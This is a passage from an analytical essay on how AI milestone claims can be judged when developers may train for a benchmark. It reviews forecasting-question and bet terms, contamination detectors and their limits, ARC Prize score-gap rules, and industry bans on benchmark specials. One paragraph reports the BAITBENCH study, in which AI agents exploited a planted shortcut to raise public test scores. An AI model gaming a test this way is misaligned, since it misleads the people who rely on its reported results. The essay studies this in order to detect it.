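This is the only rule among these prizes that measures prior knowledge directly. It also excludes language models, since one with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, 14 times the size of the original text. But the rule only penalises built-in knowledge rather than banning it, and the text is public and never changes. Winning entrants have rearranged the encyclopaedia's articles to put similar ones next to each other, which helps with this extract but perhaps with little else. Scoring the same program on a new gigabyte of text, chosen after the deadline,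 would show how much of its advantage carried over.

### Forecasting questions

People who write forecasting questions usually don't run tests themselves, so they rely on results that others announce. The simplest solution is to let a contest's organizer decide which entries count. In 2025, a Good Judgment Open question asked forecasters to predict the first-prize winner's score in that year's ARC Prize, and excluded the score of any disqualified model. That works well for a question about a contest, but the answer doesn't measure general ability, because ARC Prize had no reason to disqualify a system for being narrow.

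A question that specifies only a score is riskier. In November 2026 the Swedish company Unizen AI claimed 79.86 out of 100 on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks meant to test for abilities that superintelligence would require. When given only the objective and the data, Unizen's program scored 79.92, compared with 51.60 for the best system in the benchmark's own paper. It ran on a laptop for an estimated 20 cents. According to the company, the program uses no language model while it solves the tasks and doesn't read the benchmark's guidance. It relies on mathematical models built for each task.

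This is a company's press release about its own unofficial result on public items. Even if every figure is right, the program is a bundle of 60 solvers that would satisfy a milestone that read "an AI system scores above 75 on ASI-Bench". The company stresses that anyone can trace each score through a tamper-evident record. Such a record can show that the program produced the scores, but not whether it could do a 61st task.

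Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions meant to exclude such bundles. One, from 2020, concerns the date of the first "weakly general AI". The system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by exchanging text. It also has to score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading, do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

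Under the question's terms, one unified system must do all this, and developers may not simply join specialized programs together. Such a system could, for example, discuss its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. However, a developer could connect four specialized programs to a language model that receives their logs and describes what they are doing. The result would pass both suggested checks, even though the clause is meant to exclude it. A better check would be a fifth task that the developers learn about only on the day of the test.

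Two of the conditions limit preparation. For the SAT, the training data must contain fewer than ten of the exams, though other mathematics problems are allowed if they are arguably distinct. A specialized system could meet this condition after training on a million imitation questions, if a judge accepted them as distinct. A general model trained on the web would probably fail, even if its developers had never thought about the exam, because its training data probably includes more than ten SAT papers. Outsiders also cannot count the exams in a closed model's training data.

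For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the limit is the equivalent of 100 hours of play, or 21.6 million frames at the Atari console's 60 frames per second. Researchers commonly trained their programs on 200 million frames per game, or about 926 hours, so the limit was demanding in 2020. But it counts only play of that game, so a model that has read dozens of walkthroughs or practised on a thousand similar games could finish well within 100 hours. ARC-AGI-3's count of moves has the same weakness.

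The other question, about the "first general AI system", sets four harder requirements: passing a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, assembling a complicated model car, averaging 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in every subject, and scoring 90% on a set of programming problems. The MMLU and programming items were already public when Metaculus adopted them, so a system could reach both scores by having seen the items in training.

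Both questions can resolve without anyone running the tests, because Metaculus accepts either a credible statement by developers that their system meets the criteria or a ruling by a small panel that includes the question's author. This keeps a question from staying open when everybody believes that a system qualifies but nobody has tested it on a video game from 1984. However, conditions on training data may then depend on the word of the company that benefits from the ruling. Because the Loebner contest has stopped running, the panel has to decide what would have won it.

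Surveys have no judge to decide whether a milestone has been met. AI Impacts, a research project, asked AI researchers when AI would be able to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using "no game-specific knowledge". In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 exceeded the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection. It contained no rules for any one game, but researchers had spent years refining such methods on those same 57 games, and the program trained separately on each game for far longer than any person could play.

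Whether Agent57 met the description depends on whether the program or its designers had to lack the knowledge. The program started each game without any, but its designers had some. In Chollet's terms, the phrase excludes knowledge only in the system-centric sense. Respondents may have read it either way, and an average of their dates would mix predictions about two different achievements. Other items in the survey avoided this ambiguity by limiting the amount of practice. One allowed 20 minutes on each Atari game, and another asked about beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played.

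### Bets

Bets tend to have briefer written terms than forecasting questions, because the two sides know each other and expect to agree on the result. In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected very rapid progress. Their offer listed several achievements, including more than 80% on every MMLU subject, more than 90% on the MATH benchmark and a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge. The gold medal would count only if the questions were clearly not in the training data.

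That condition is sound, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the milestone has been reached. But Barnett and Besiroglu attached it to the achievement that needed it least, since the olympiad has new problems every year and the Grand Challenge already required the system to be public beforehand. The clauses for MMLU and MATH had no such condition, although both benchmarks had been on the web for over a year. Those clauses also allowed an ensemble of several models working together, so a developer could have trained one model for each of MMLU's 57 subjects and met the terms with a system that nobody would call general.

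In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The bet has no general clause on contamination or special training, but several of the task descriptions partly rule these out. For example, the AI has to follow the plot of a film it hasn't seen before, without help from reviews, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

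The phrase "almost any new video game" protects against task-specific engineering because a developer can prepare for one named game but not for every game that studios will release in 2027. However, it leaves open how many games a judge must try and how new they must be. If the AI learns eight games out of ten, the two sides could also disagree about whether that counts as "almost any". Special training hardly matters for tasks such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, because a developer who could train a system to do that would have achieved what the bet is about.

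### A worked draft

Suppose two people want to bet on the claim that "by the end of 2029, AI will be able to learn unfamiliar office work as well as people do". As it stands, either could claim victory on almost any evidence. The following terms would make it more definite:

1. Bar: One system must match or beat the median human tester on at least 10 of 12 kinds of office task. The judges will publish its score on each kind.
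2. Freeze date: The developer must fix the model and its harness by 1 March 2029 and change neither until testing ends.
3. Item source: After the freeze date, designers with no ties to an AI company will invent the 12 kinds of task, each with its own software and rules. They will discard any kind that a weak open model can do after training on common office programs. They will keep the tasks secret during testing and publish them afterwards.
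4. Permitted preparation: Before the freeze date, the developer may train the model on anything, including invented office tasks.
5. Harness: The system may use only memory and tools that the developer's ordinary customers can use unchanged. It may write its own notes and programs during the test. It gets one attempt at each task, with the same instructions and time limit as the human testers.
6. Disclosure: The developer must describe any training aimed at this bet and any help that people gave the system during the test. The judges will publish every official run, including failures.
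7. Judges: Three people, named in advance and with no stake in the result, will rule by majority and give written reasons. They may reject a result that satisfies the wording but not the claim only if all three agree.
8. Doubtful compliance: If a system reaches the bar but the judges can't establish that the developer kept to clauses 2 and 5, they will record the result as "score reached, conditions unconfirmed", and both sides will keep their money.

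The fourth clause allows a company to invent 100,000 office programs and train its model on all of them. The company can't know which 12 kinds to prepare for, because the designers start work only after the model is fixed. If this practice enables the model to learn an unfamiliar program, the model has the ability that the bet is about. A stricter clause would also exclude training that makes a model useful in offices, and no judge could enforce it against a closed model.

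A bundle of specialized programs would have trouble with these terms for the same reason, so the draft doesn't need to define "unified". Excluding such bundles depends mostly on the clause on item source. If the designers produced 12 slightly altered spreadsheets, a narrow system could pass, so they have to try each kind on a weak model first. They would also need human testers who had never used anything similar.

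The harness clause would catch a company that hired people to write advice about the tasks during the test, if the judges found out. It would allow a new memory feature only if the company had already released it to customers. This will occasionally exclude a good idea, but a company with more than two years' notice before the freeze date has time to release it.

The last clause matters most for a closed model, and it changes what a forecast means. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that some system will reach the bar and, if one does, a 50% chance that the judges can confirm compliance. If an unconfirmed result counts as a success, the forecast should be 40%. If it counts as a failure, the forecast should be 20%. If it cancels the bet, as in the draft, the forecaster should consider only the cases in which the bet stands, which gives 0.20/(0.20 + 0.60) = 25%. A reader who sees only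 the final number can't tell which rule the forecaster used.

The choice of how to count unconfirmed results also affects what developers do. If they count as successes, a company gains nothing by opening its records. Counting them as failures gives a company that wants the credit a reason to cooperate, but a real advance by a secretive company will go unrecognized. Cancelling the bet is fair to two people who have no influence over the company. For a public milestone, counting unconfirmed results as failures could be dangerous, because governments or investors might ignore a system that has the ability. Publishing the score and the doubt about it separately would be better.

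## Detecting test-directed training from a model's behaviour

If a company keeps its training data and methods secret, an outsider can still question the model and study its replies. Researchers have developed many tests for traces of benchmark items. Some need the training data, others need log-probabilities, which record how likely each token was according to the model, and the least demanding need only the model's answers. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers increasingly restrict log-probabilities, so outsiders testing closed models often have only the answers to work with.

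### Copies in the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for test items, usually by flagging any document that shares a long run of words with a test question. Developers can clean their own data this way, but outsiders can't search the data behind a closed model. The search also misses test questions that have been rephrased or translated, as shown by a 2023 experiment cited in *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026). In that experiment, a model with 13 billion parameters that trained on such questions matched far larger models.

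A canary string lets outsiders do a limited version of this search. The benchmark's author puts a long random code in every file and asks developers to discard any document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it almost certainly trained on text that included the code, since 32 hexadecimal digits have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. But that text may have been a web page about the benchmark that contained none of the questions. A model that can't complete the code may still have trained on the questions, either because it saw the code too rarely to memorize it or because it saw a copy of the questions without the code.

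### The order of the questions

Benchmark authors usually publish their questions in a fixed but arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to favour that order over any other. Oren and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023). The tester joins the questions into one long text in the published order and obtains its log-probability, then does the same for m random shuffles. If the model is clean, the published order is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. Let k be the number of shuffles that are at least as likely as the published order. The chance that a clean model would rank the published order this high is

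p = (k + 1)/(m + 1)

If the published order is more likely than all of 99 shuffles, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four shuffles are more likely than it, p = 0.05. With m shuffles, p can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so a tester who wants p = 0.001 needs at least 999 shuffles and must run the whole benchmark through the model for each one. Oren and colleagues also describe a version that splits the benchmark into parts, which needs less computation and detects more.

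The tester chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) says such tests provably control false positives. That guarantee holds only if the published order of the questions is arbitrary. If they run from easy to hard, even a clean model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. In an early application, *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the test on open models with about seven billion parameters, at a false-alarm rate of 0.001, and reported contamination in all but one. The test needs log-probabilities, so it can't be run on most closed models. It also misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

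### Watermarked questions

An organizer can watermark test questions before releasing them. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite each question, favouring a secret part of the vocabulary called the "green" tokens. In one rewritten question, 73% of the tokens were green. A model that has overfitted to the rewritten questions will predict green tokens too often.

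For example, if half the vocabulary is green and a tester collects 1,000 independent predictions, a clean model should produce about 500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 16. It would reach 560 in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. The tester needs the model's predicted next token at many points in the text. This requires less access than a full set of log-probabilities, but more than some providers allow.

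This signal depends on test items being repeated in the training data. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) inserted each test item four times into a training corpus of two billion tokens. With a moderately strong watermark, the green-token test missed the contamination, but STAMP, a rival method that also uses watermarked rephrasings, detected it. A stronger watermark would help the green-token test but distort the questions more. Neither method can help with a benchmark already published without a watermark.

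### Fresh copies and rewordings

Some methods of detecting test-directed training need only a record of the model's right and wrong answers. GSM1k, from 2024, is a set of new arithmetic problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Opoku and Banahene report that accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems for some model families and hardly at all for others. If the new problems are no harder and the drop is too large to be chance, it suggests that the model benefited from seeing the old ones. For a model that solves about 80% of problems, scores on two equally hard sets of 1,000 will differ by more than 3.5 percentage points by chance about once in 20 comparisons.

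It takes less work to reword the published questions, keeping the facts and answers the same, and check whether a model does better on the original wording. But rewording can make a question harder. In a reanalysis that Opoku and Banahene cite, models that had not seen the HellaSwag questions in training still scored about 21 points higher on the originals than on paraphrases. To estimate the effect of rewording alone, Opoku and Banahene therefore wrote a separate set of questions that had never been public, reworded those too, and measured the gap in scores between the two versions.

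Researchers audited five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC Challenge and found no advantage that pointed to prior exposure. To test how reliable this finding was, they deliberately trained four models on the original wording of 100 questions. Compared with questions that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two wordings measures only the six-point difference, so it misses about three quarters of the effect (interval 50% to 113%). The researchers' formal rule for declaring contamination was even weaker, detecting a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

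### Detectors on current models

Lau and colleagues built a detector that needs only a model's text output. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether it produces the correct next token, then repeats the test with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts usually help if the document is new to the model, but tend to interfere if the model has memorized it.

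On 11 open models with known training data, the largest with 14 billion parameters, this method detected 89% of the datasets the models had trained on, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen datasets. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so some of this accuracy may come from differences between older and newer text.

The method didn't carry over to commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had probably seen scored close to datasets from 2026. MMLU, which has been on the web for years, scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models. Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal partly to the models' ability. A strong model predicts familiar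 kinds of text correctly with or without the extracts, so few of its predictions change. The method also requires the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow with newer models.

Reinforcement learning weakens detection further. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that detectors could identify models fine-tuned on benchmark items, but that even brief reinforcement learning afterwards hid most of the signals they rely on. Since reinforcement learning is a normal stage in training a reasoning model, a company could hide these signals without meaning to. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions seems to weaken detection less. In Lau and colleagues' tests, it left detection of pretraining data about as good as before for all but one model.

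*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes a detector that cuts off the model's written reasoning, since a model that still answers well may be recalling the answers. The detector needs 50 to 100 questions if the tester can see the model's numerical score for each token, 200 to 500 if the tester knows only which answers were right, and about 1,000 if the answer key is secret. Many milestone tests are smaller than that, including ARC-AGI-3, which has 55 semi-private games, and Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which began with 50 problems.

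Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain why small tests are a problem. Suppose a detector gives each item a score. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones, and let α be the share of the benchmark that leaked. To have an 80% chance of detecting the leak, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the tester needs roughly

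m = (2.486/(α · e))²

items. If e is 0.5 and every item leaked, 25 items are enough. If only a tenth leaked, the tester needs about 2,470. A test with 100 items can reveal a leak only if it affected about half of them. These figures are rough, because Shihab and colleagues found that the formula gave unreliable sample sizes when the prescribed number of items was small. But they explain why a finding of "no evidence of contamination" means little unless the tester also states how large a leak the test could have detected.

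In practice, audits often reach the wrong conclusion. Shihab and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits (60%) were correct. One cause of false alarms is a poor comparison set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examines methods including dataset inference, which tests whether a suspect benchmark looks more like training data than an unseen set does. If the two sets differ in some other way, such as style, the method can flag a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark.

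### Gemini 3 and the colour code

The ARC Prize Foundation's evidence about Gemini 3, mentioned earlier, comes from the model's written reasoning. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks store each puzzle as arrays of digits from 0 to 9, and each digit stands for a colour when people view the puzzle. Gemini 3 Deep Think received only the digits, with no key to the colours, but its reasoning matched two of them correctly: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

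The match with ARC's colours is unlikely to be a coincidence or to come from another common code. In the standard colour numbering for text terminals, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The model had therefore almost certainly trained on material that used ARC's colours, and it recognized the format from the arrays alone.

The line is little evidence either way on whether Gemini 3 also practised on generated puzzles, as *ARC-AGI-3* suggests it did. A model trained on a million of them could have written it, but so could a model that had learned the colour code from ordinary web text, since the original puzzles had been public since 2019. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine whether the exposure was accidental or intentional. The line also isn't evidence of memorized answers, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule.

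The foundation first published the line in its analysis of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025), and both later papers repeat it, so all three rely on the same observation. A more informative experiment would renumber the colours at random and check whether the model's score falls. Renumbering leaves most of the rules intact, so a large fall would mean the score depended on the familiar colour numbering. A stable score would be harder to interpret, because a company could have renumbered the colours in its own practice puzzles too.

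### The gap between public and private scores

An organizer with a private set can compare a system's scores on public and private items. ARC Prize accepts an outside team's result only if its public and semi-private scores agree to within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The ranges differ because the public items are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1, about equally hard in ARC-AGI-2 and harder in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize also warns that a gap that narrows over time can be a sign that the semi-private set has leaked, so a small gap is not always reassuring.

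Both readings can be correct. Let a be the score that a system would get on a set without any exposure to it, and x the extra points it gets from exposure. Then

public score − private score = (a_public − a_private) + (x_public − x_private)

The first bracket reflects the difference in difficulty and the second the difference in exposure. When ARC Prize checks a new submission from an outside team, it can assume the team has never seen the semi-private items, so x_private is zero. A public score that is much too high then suggests the system was fitted to the public items. The warning about a narrowing gap applies to a benchmark that companies have used for some time. Their models have already gained whatever they can from the public items, so a shrinking gap may mean x_private has started to rise.

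A gap can also narrow for innocent reasons. If models improve from 60% on the public set and 50% on the private set to 98% and 97%, the gap falls from ten points to one because scores can't exceed 100%. For ARC-AGI-3, a leak may even widen the gap. If the semi-private games are easier, as the policy states, systems should already score higher on them, and a leak would increase that lead. But in the one comparison described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which doesn't fit the policy's account.

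The three-point range for ARC-AGI-2 is also narrow compared with chance variation. If each set has 120 puzzles and a system has an even chance of solving each one, its two scores will differ by more than three points about two times in three, even without any exposure. Lower scores vary less, but the rule could still reject many honest entries.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured score gaps in a setting where they knew the possible causes. They gave AI agents machine learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on public test data but didn't work on hidden data. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop from public to hidden data was 25 points in runs that AI judges classed as cheating and half a point in the others. But 69% of the runs classed as honest also did at least slightly worse on the hidden data, so only a large drop is informative.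 The judges also saw the hidden scores before they decided, which probably made the two groups look more distinct.

### Practice that leaves no item to find

Most of these methods look for traces of particular test items. A company could train a model on a million grid puzzles of its own without including a single test item. An overlap search would find nothing, and the puzzles would have no canary string, watermark or published order. A fresh copy of the benchmark wouldn't help either, because it would contain the same type of question the model has practised. This practice raises x_public and x_private by similar amounts, so most of its effect cancels out in the formula for the score gap.

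Even training on actual test items can affect a model's performance on all questions of that type. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained two small models on the published wording of 60 out of 120 arithmetic questions. They then measured how much better each model did on the published wording than on rewordings. This advantage was 1.8 points larger for the 60 training questions than for the other 60 in one model, and half a point smaller in the other. A detector that compared the two halves would have found almost no difference, because the models had apparently learned the style of the whole set.

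A model that can work out new puzzles and a model that has practised on a million similar ones may give the same answers to every question on the test. If they do, no analysis of those answers can tell the models apart, so an outsider has to look at how they do on other tasks.

### Whether uneven performance would reveal it

A model trained heavily for one test should do much better on it than on unrelated tasks, and an outsider can measure both. A small network that scores 76% on grid puzzles and can't do anything else is obviously specialized, but large models trained on many kinds of material are harder to judge.

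In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated about 1,500 tasks that an AI system carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 recorded solutions. They say they first removed material that overlapped with the benchmarks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests the same kind of work, rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. It also improved on the other 11 benchmarks they tried. Its pass rate on AutomationBench, a test of business automation, rose from 5.5% to 17.2%, and its score on MATH-500 from 96.9% to 98.9%.

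Practice on terminal tasks raised the model's Terminal-Bench score by 14 points, but an outsider who saw only the final scores would have little reason to suspect it. The gap between the model's Terminal-Bench score and its lower AutomationBench score grew only slightly, from 41 points to 43. Its Terminal-Bench score went from 50 points below its MATH-500 score to 38 below, so by that comparison its performance became more even, though MATH-500 had almost no room to rise. Much of the improvement was general, so this isn't a clear case of task-specific engineering.

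Uneven performance can also have causes other than test-directed training. Chollet and colleagues attribute it to current models' reasoning being dependent on their knowledge of each field, and a company may train its models mostly on programming because its customers want that. An outsider needs an estimate of what a score should have been before calling it suspicious. Suppose a model's other results predict a score of 50% on some test, with a typical error of 10 points. A score of 90% would be hard to explain without special preparation, but a score of 60% would be unremarkable, even though the extra 10 points could carry the model past a milestone set at 55%. Such predictions also require results from earlier models on the same test, which a new held-out task family doesn't have. Uneven performance also wouldn't reveal a company that had prepared for every well-known benchmark, because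 its model would appear to be good at everything.

Changing a test's format while keeping the ability it measures is more promising. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this by comparing questions with and without lettered options, and they found evidence of practice on a format without relying on any leaked item. An organizer could similarly rebuild some ARC-AGI-3 games on boards with hexagonal cells and test people and models on both versions. If people did equally well on both but a model's score fell by 40 points, the model's success would depend heavily on the square grid. However, square grids are also common in ordinary training data, so the fall wouldn't show whether anyone had prepared the model for the benchmark.

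## Inspection, retraining and proof when developers keep their methods secret

A model's answers seldom reveal how its developer trained it, so an organizer enforcing a ban on task-specific engineering needs to inspect the engineering itself or get the developer's help. The computer industry has had such bans for decades, and they have been somewhat effective because they apply to products that rivals and customers can buy and take apart.

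### The ban on benchmark specials

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry association, sets tests for database systems. Its TPC-C test simulates a company handling orders and measures how many a system processes per minute. The specification, TPC (2010), prohibits "benchmark specials", meaning implementations that improve benchmark results but not real-world performance or pricing. This definition is close to that of task-specific engineering.

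The specification lists eight questions for identifying a special:

1. Is the product generally available, documented and supported?
2. Do restrictions limit its use outside TPC tests?
3. Does it fit poorly into the larger product?
4. Does it exploit the test's limited nature in a way that wouldn't help in the market the test represents?
5. Does the vendor discourage customers from using it?
6. Does it require uncommon skill to use?
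7. Is its pricing unusual?
8. Do customers in that market use it, or is there evidence that many will?

No single answer settles the matter. The judges weigh all the evidence and need only a clear preponderance, not certainty.

In the early 1990s, according to Tech Monitor, a consultancy called the Standish Group charged that Oracle's database had a poorly documented option, the discrete transaction, that bypassed many of the features that protect data from corruption. Standish said the option kept just enough of them to run an earlier test, TPC-A. If Standish was right, asking the questions could have exposed the option, which did badly on the first and worse on the fourth. Auditors had approved the disputed results, so checking that a company followed a test's procedure doesn't necessarily reveal that a product was built for the test.

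TPC-C also requires a company to publish a full report of how it set up its system. The association's rules (TPC, 2024) provide for certified independent auditors and allow results to be formally challenged and withdrawn. A rival who suspects a benchmark special can therefore study the report, obtain the product and challenge the result.

### SPEC and Intel's compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) tests processors by timing them on real programs. A compiler first translates each program into instructions for the processor, and a better compiler makes the same processor look faster. In February 2024, SPEC ruled against an Intel compiler for using advance knowledge of the code and data of one benchmark program, xalancbmk, to make a change with "narrow applicability". The ruling appears on the affected result pages, such as SPEC's *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem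 SR860 V3* (2023).

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* counts more than 2,500 affected results, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* counts more than 2,600. "Invalidates" is stronger than SPEC's wording. SPEC said it would no longer publish results that used the optimization, and it left the old ones in its database for historical reference.

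Speeding up one program has a limited effect on SPEC's overall score, which is the geometric mean of ten programs' scores. On the Lenovo page, xalancbmk scored 30.8 and the overall score was 15.2. If the optimization had doubled xalancbmk's score, it would have raised the overall score by about 7%, from about 14.2 to 15.2. The doubling is an assumption for illustration, but the result fits the single-digit gain that ServeTheHome estimated.

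Outsiders could see the effect by comparing scores with and without the optimization. ServeTheHome compared two servers with nearly identical processor cores. The newer server ran at higher speeds and used a later compiler without the optimization. It was faster on nine of the ten programs but slower on xalancbmk. This comparison became possible only after Intel had removed the optimization, and SPEC added its notes even later, so anyone who had bought a server because of the earlier scores learned of the problem too late.

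SPEC has since written more precise tests into the rules for its 2026 benchmarks. A method is a special if it recognizes a benchmark by its name or a similar sign, if the compiler contains part of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. It is not a special if it speeds up part of at least one independently written, widely used program by more than 1.75%. Testers compare the median of ten runs with the method on against runs with it off. If a method meets both standards or neither, SPEC uses judgment, for example by considering whether the method would ever take effect in a real program.

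The 1.75% test is lenient, since a method could double a benchmark score and pass by making one other program 2% faster. But SPEC can demand the source code and test inputs behind a claim that another program runs faster. It employs no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, though any member can request the raw files behind a published score and must receive them within ten working days. Many members compete with one another, so they have a reason to ask.

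SPEC's method of comparison requires switching the suspect feature off. Nobody can switch off a million practice puzzles after a model has trained on them, so finding out what they contributed requires training the model again without them.

### Retraining in the MineRL contests

One series of AI contests made retraining part of its rules. Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, asked for programs that could learn to obtain a diamond in the video game *Minecraft*, which takes a long chain of steps, such as gathering wood and making better and better tools. The organizers supplied recordings of people playing, containing over 60 million pairs of a game state and the action the player took in it.

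In the final round, entrants submitted the code that trains a program, and the organizers ran it from scratch on their own machines. The code could use the recordings and up to eight million frames of new play, about 111 hours at the game's 20 frames per second. Secretly training a program on a billion frames beforehand gave a team no direct advantage, because the organizers discarded whatever the program had learned. The organizers could also replay the recordings with altered graphics, so a program fitted to the published graphics would not work.

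The rules also barred entrants from relying heavily on their own knowledge of *Minecraft* or writing any of the program's behaviour by hand, for example as a script that chops wood and then makes a table. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) reports that the organizers disguised the actions and observations as numbers without meaningful labels, which made this ban easier to enforce. A programmer who doesn't know which numbers mean "attack" or "three logs" can't easily write such a script, so the program has to learn the meanings from the recordings and from play.

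In terms of Chollet's formula, the cap on frames limits experience, and the disguise removes some of the prior knowledge that developers could supply. Counting moves during a test does neither for a model that is already trained. But every team knew that the task was to find a diamond in *Minecraft*. A team could design its training code to learn one skill for wood, another for stone and another for iron, and that design would still work despite the disguise and the retraining. The organizers would still have to judge whether it relied too heavily on knowledge of the game. Their prediction that the best entries would be "highly task and domain agnostic" isn't evidence that the entries were, because they wrote it before the contest.

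The method is also demanding. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond in the first year, and that the organizers planned to clarify their rules. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) reports that sponsors including Microsoft Research paid for the computing needed to retrain and evaluate entries in the next contest.

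### Why nobody can retrain a frontier model

The largest AI models cost far too much to retrain for a test. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A single billion-dollar retraining would cost as much as 100,000 test runs at ARC Prize's normal limit of $10,000 per run.

Besides money, an organizer would need tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to retrain a model, and the company's permission to use data that it may have licensed or collected from its customers. Companies also train models in many stages, some of which rely on human raters or on the output of earlier models, so no single program reproduces the whole process. An organizer also couldn't disguise the material the way MineRL did, because a useful language model has to learn from ordinary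 text, which includes whatever people have written about the test.

Retraining remains feasible for small systems. The Tiny Recursive Model on ARC Prize's community leaderboard has seven million parameters, and an organizer could train it from scratch for very little money. A contest could therefore require retraining for systems built entirely by the entrants. However, most of the strongest entries depend on a large model that someone else trained.

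### Code audits and contracts

ARC Prize's rules for outside teams show how much an audit can leave out. To qualify for verification, a team must publish its full solution, which ARC Prize defines as everything needed to *run* the model. Downloadable weights alone are not enough. Staff audit the code and run the solution on hidden items, which can confirm the score without reproducing the training. The policy also sets no limit on pretraining.

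Eric Pang's entry, which ARC Prize verified at 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, uses a language model to write and improve a growing library of Python programs. Readers of the published code can check whether Pang supplied rules for solving the puzzles, but not what the language model had been trained on. A code audit is therefore good at detecting task-specific engineering in the software around a model but poor at detecting it in the model's training, where large companies put most of their effort.

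An organizer can ask a company to promise in a contract that it did no such training, just as ARC Prize asks for agreements on data retention. ARC Prize can open an investigation if it has "reason to believe" that someone targeted its hidden sets, and the investigation can lead to the penalties described earlier. This standard is easier to apply than one that demands proof beyond doubt, and it resembles the TPC's approach. But the TPC's judges have a disclosure report and a product to examine, while ARC Prize may have only a suspicious score.

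How well a contract deters cheating depends on both the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company values a milestone at $50 million and thinks there is a 2% chance that anyone will discover its special training. A purely self-interested company would cheat unless the penalty cost it more than $50 million/0.02 = $2.5 billion, which no benchmark organizer could impose. If former employees or inspectors raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a loss of just over $100 million is enough, and damage to a large company's reputation could plausibly cost that much. A contract therefore deters cheating much better if it also lets someone check the company's promise, for example by interviewing staff and searching the training data.

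### The revenue rule

ARC Prize's revenue threshold for commercial providers, described earlier, relies on customer pressure to keep companies honest. It excludes one kind of narrow system, since a start-up whose only product solves grid puzzles would struggle to earn $10 million a month.

Customers can punish a company only for weaknesses they notice, and training a model for one test need not make it worse at anything else. If a company generated a million puzzles with solutions of 2,000 tokens each, the solutions would total two billion tokens, or 0.01% of a training set of 20 trillion. A customer who uses the model to write contracts would see no difference.

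Intel's compiler is direct evidence against relying on this pressure alone. Intel had tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue and customers who ran real programs on its processors, yet its compiler contained an optimization that SPEC judged too narrow. Those customers cared about general performance, but they also compared benchmark scores before buying, which gave Intel a reason to raise the scores. Revenue makes it less likely that a model is good only at the test, but it is weak evidence of whether the model's score is inflated. That matters because a milestone set at a fixed threshold depends on the score.

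### What disclosure laws require

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. One, the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, providers must name large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, describe other sources more generally, and report whether they trained on synthetic data and, if so, which models produced it.

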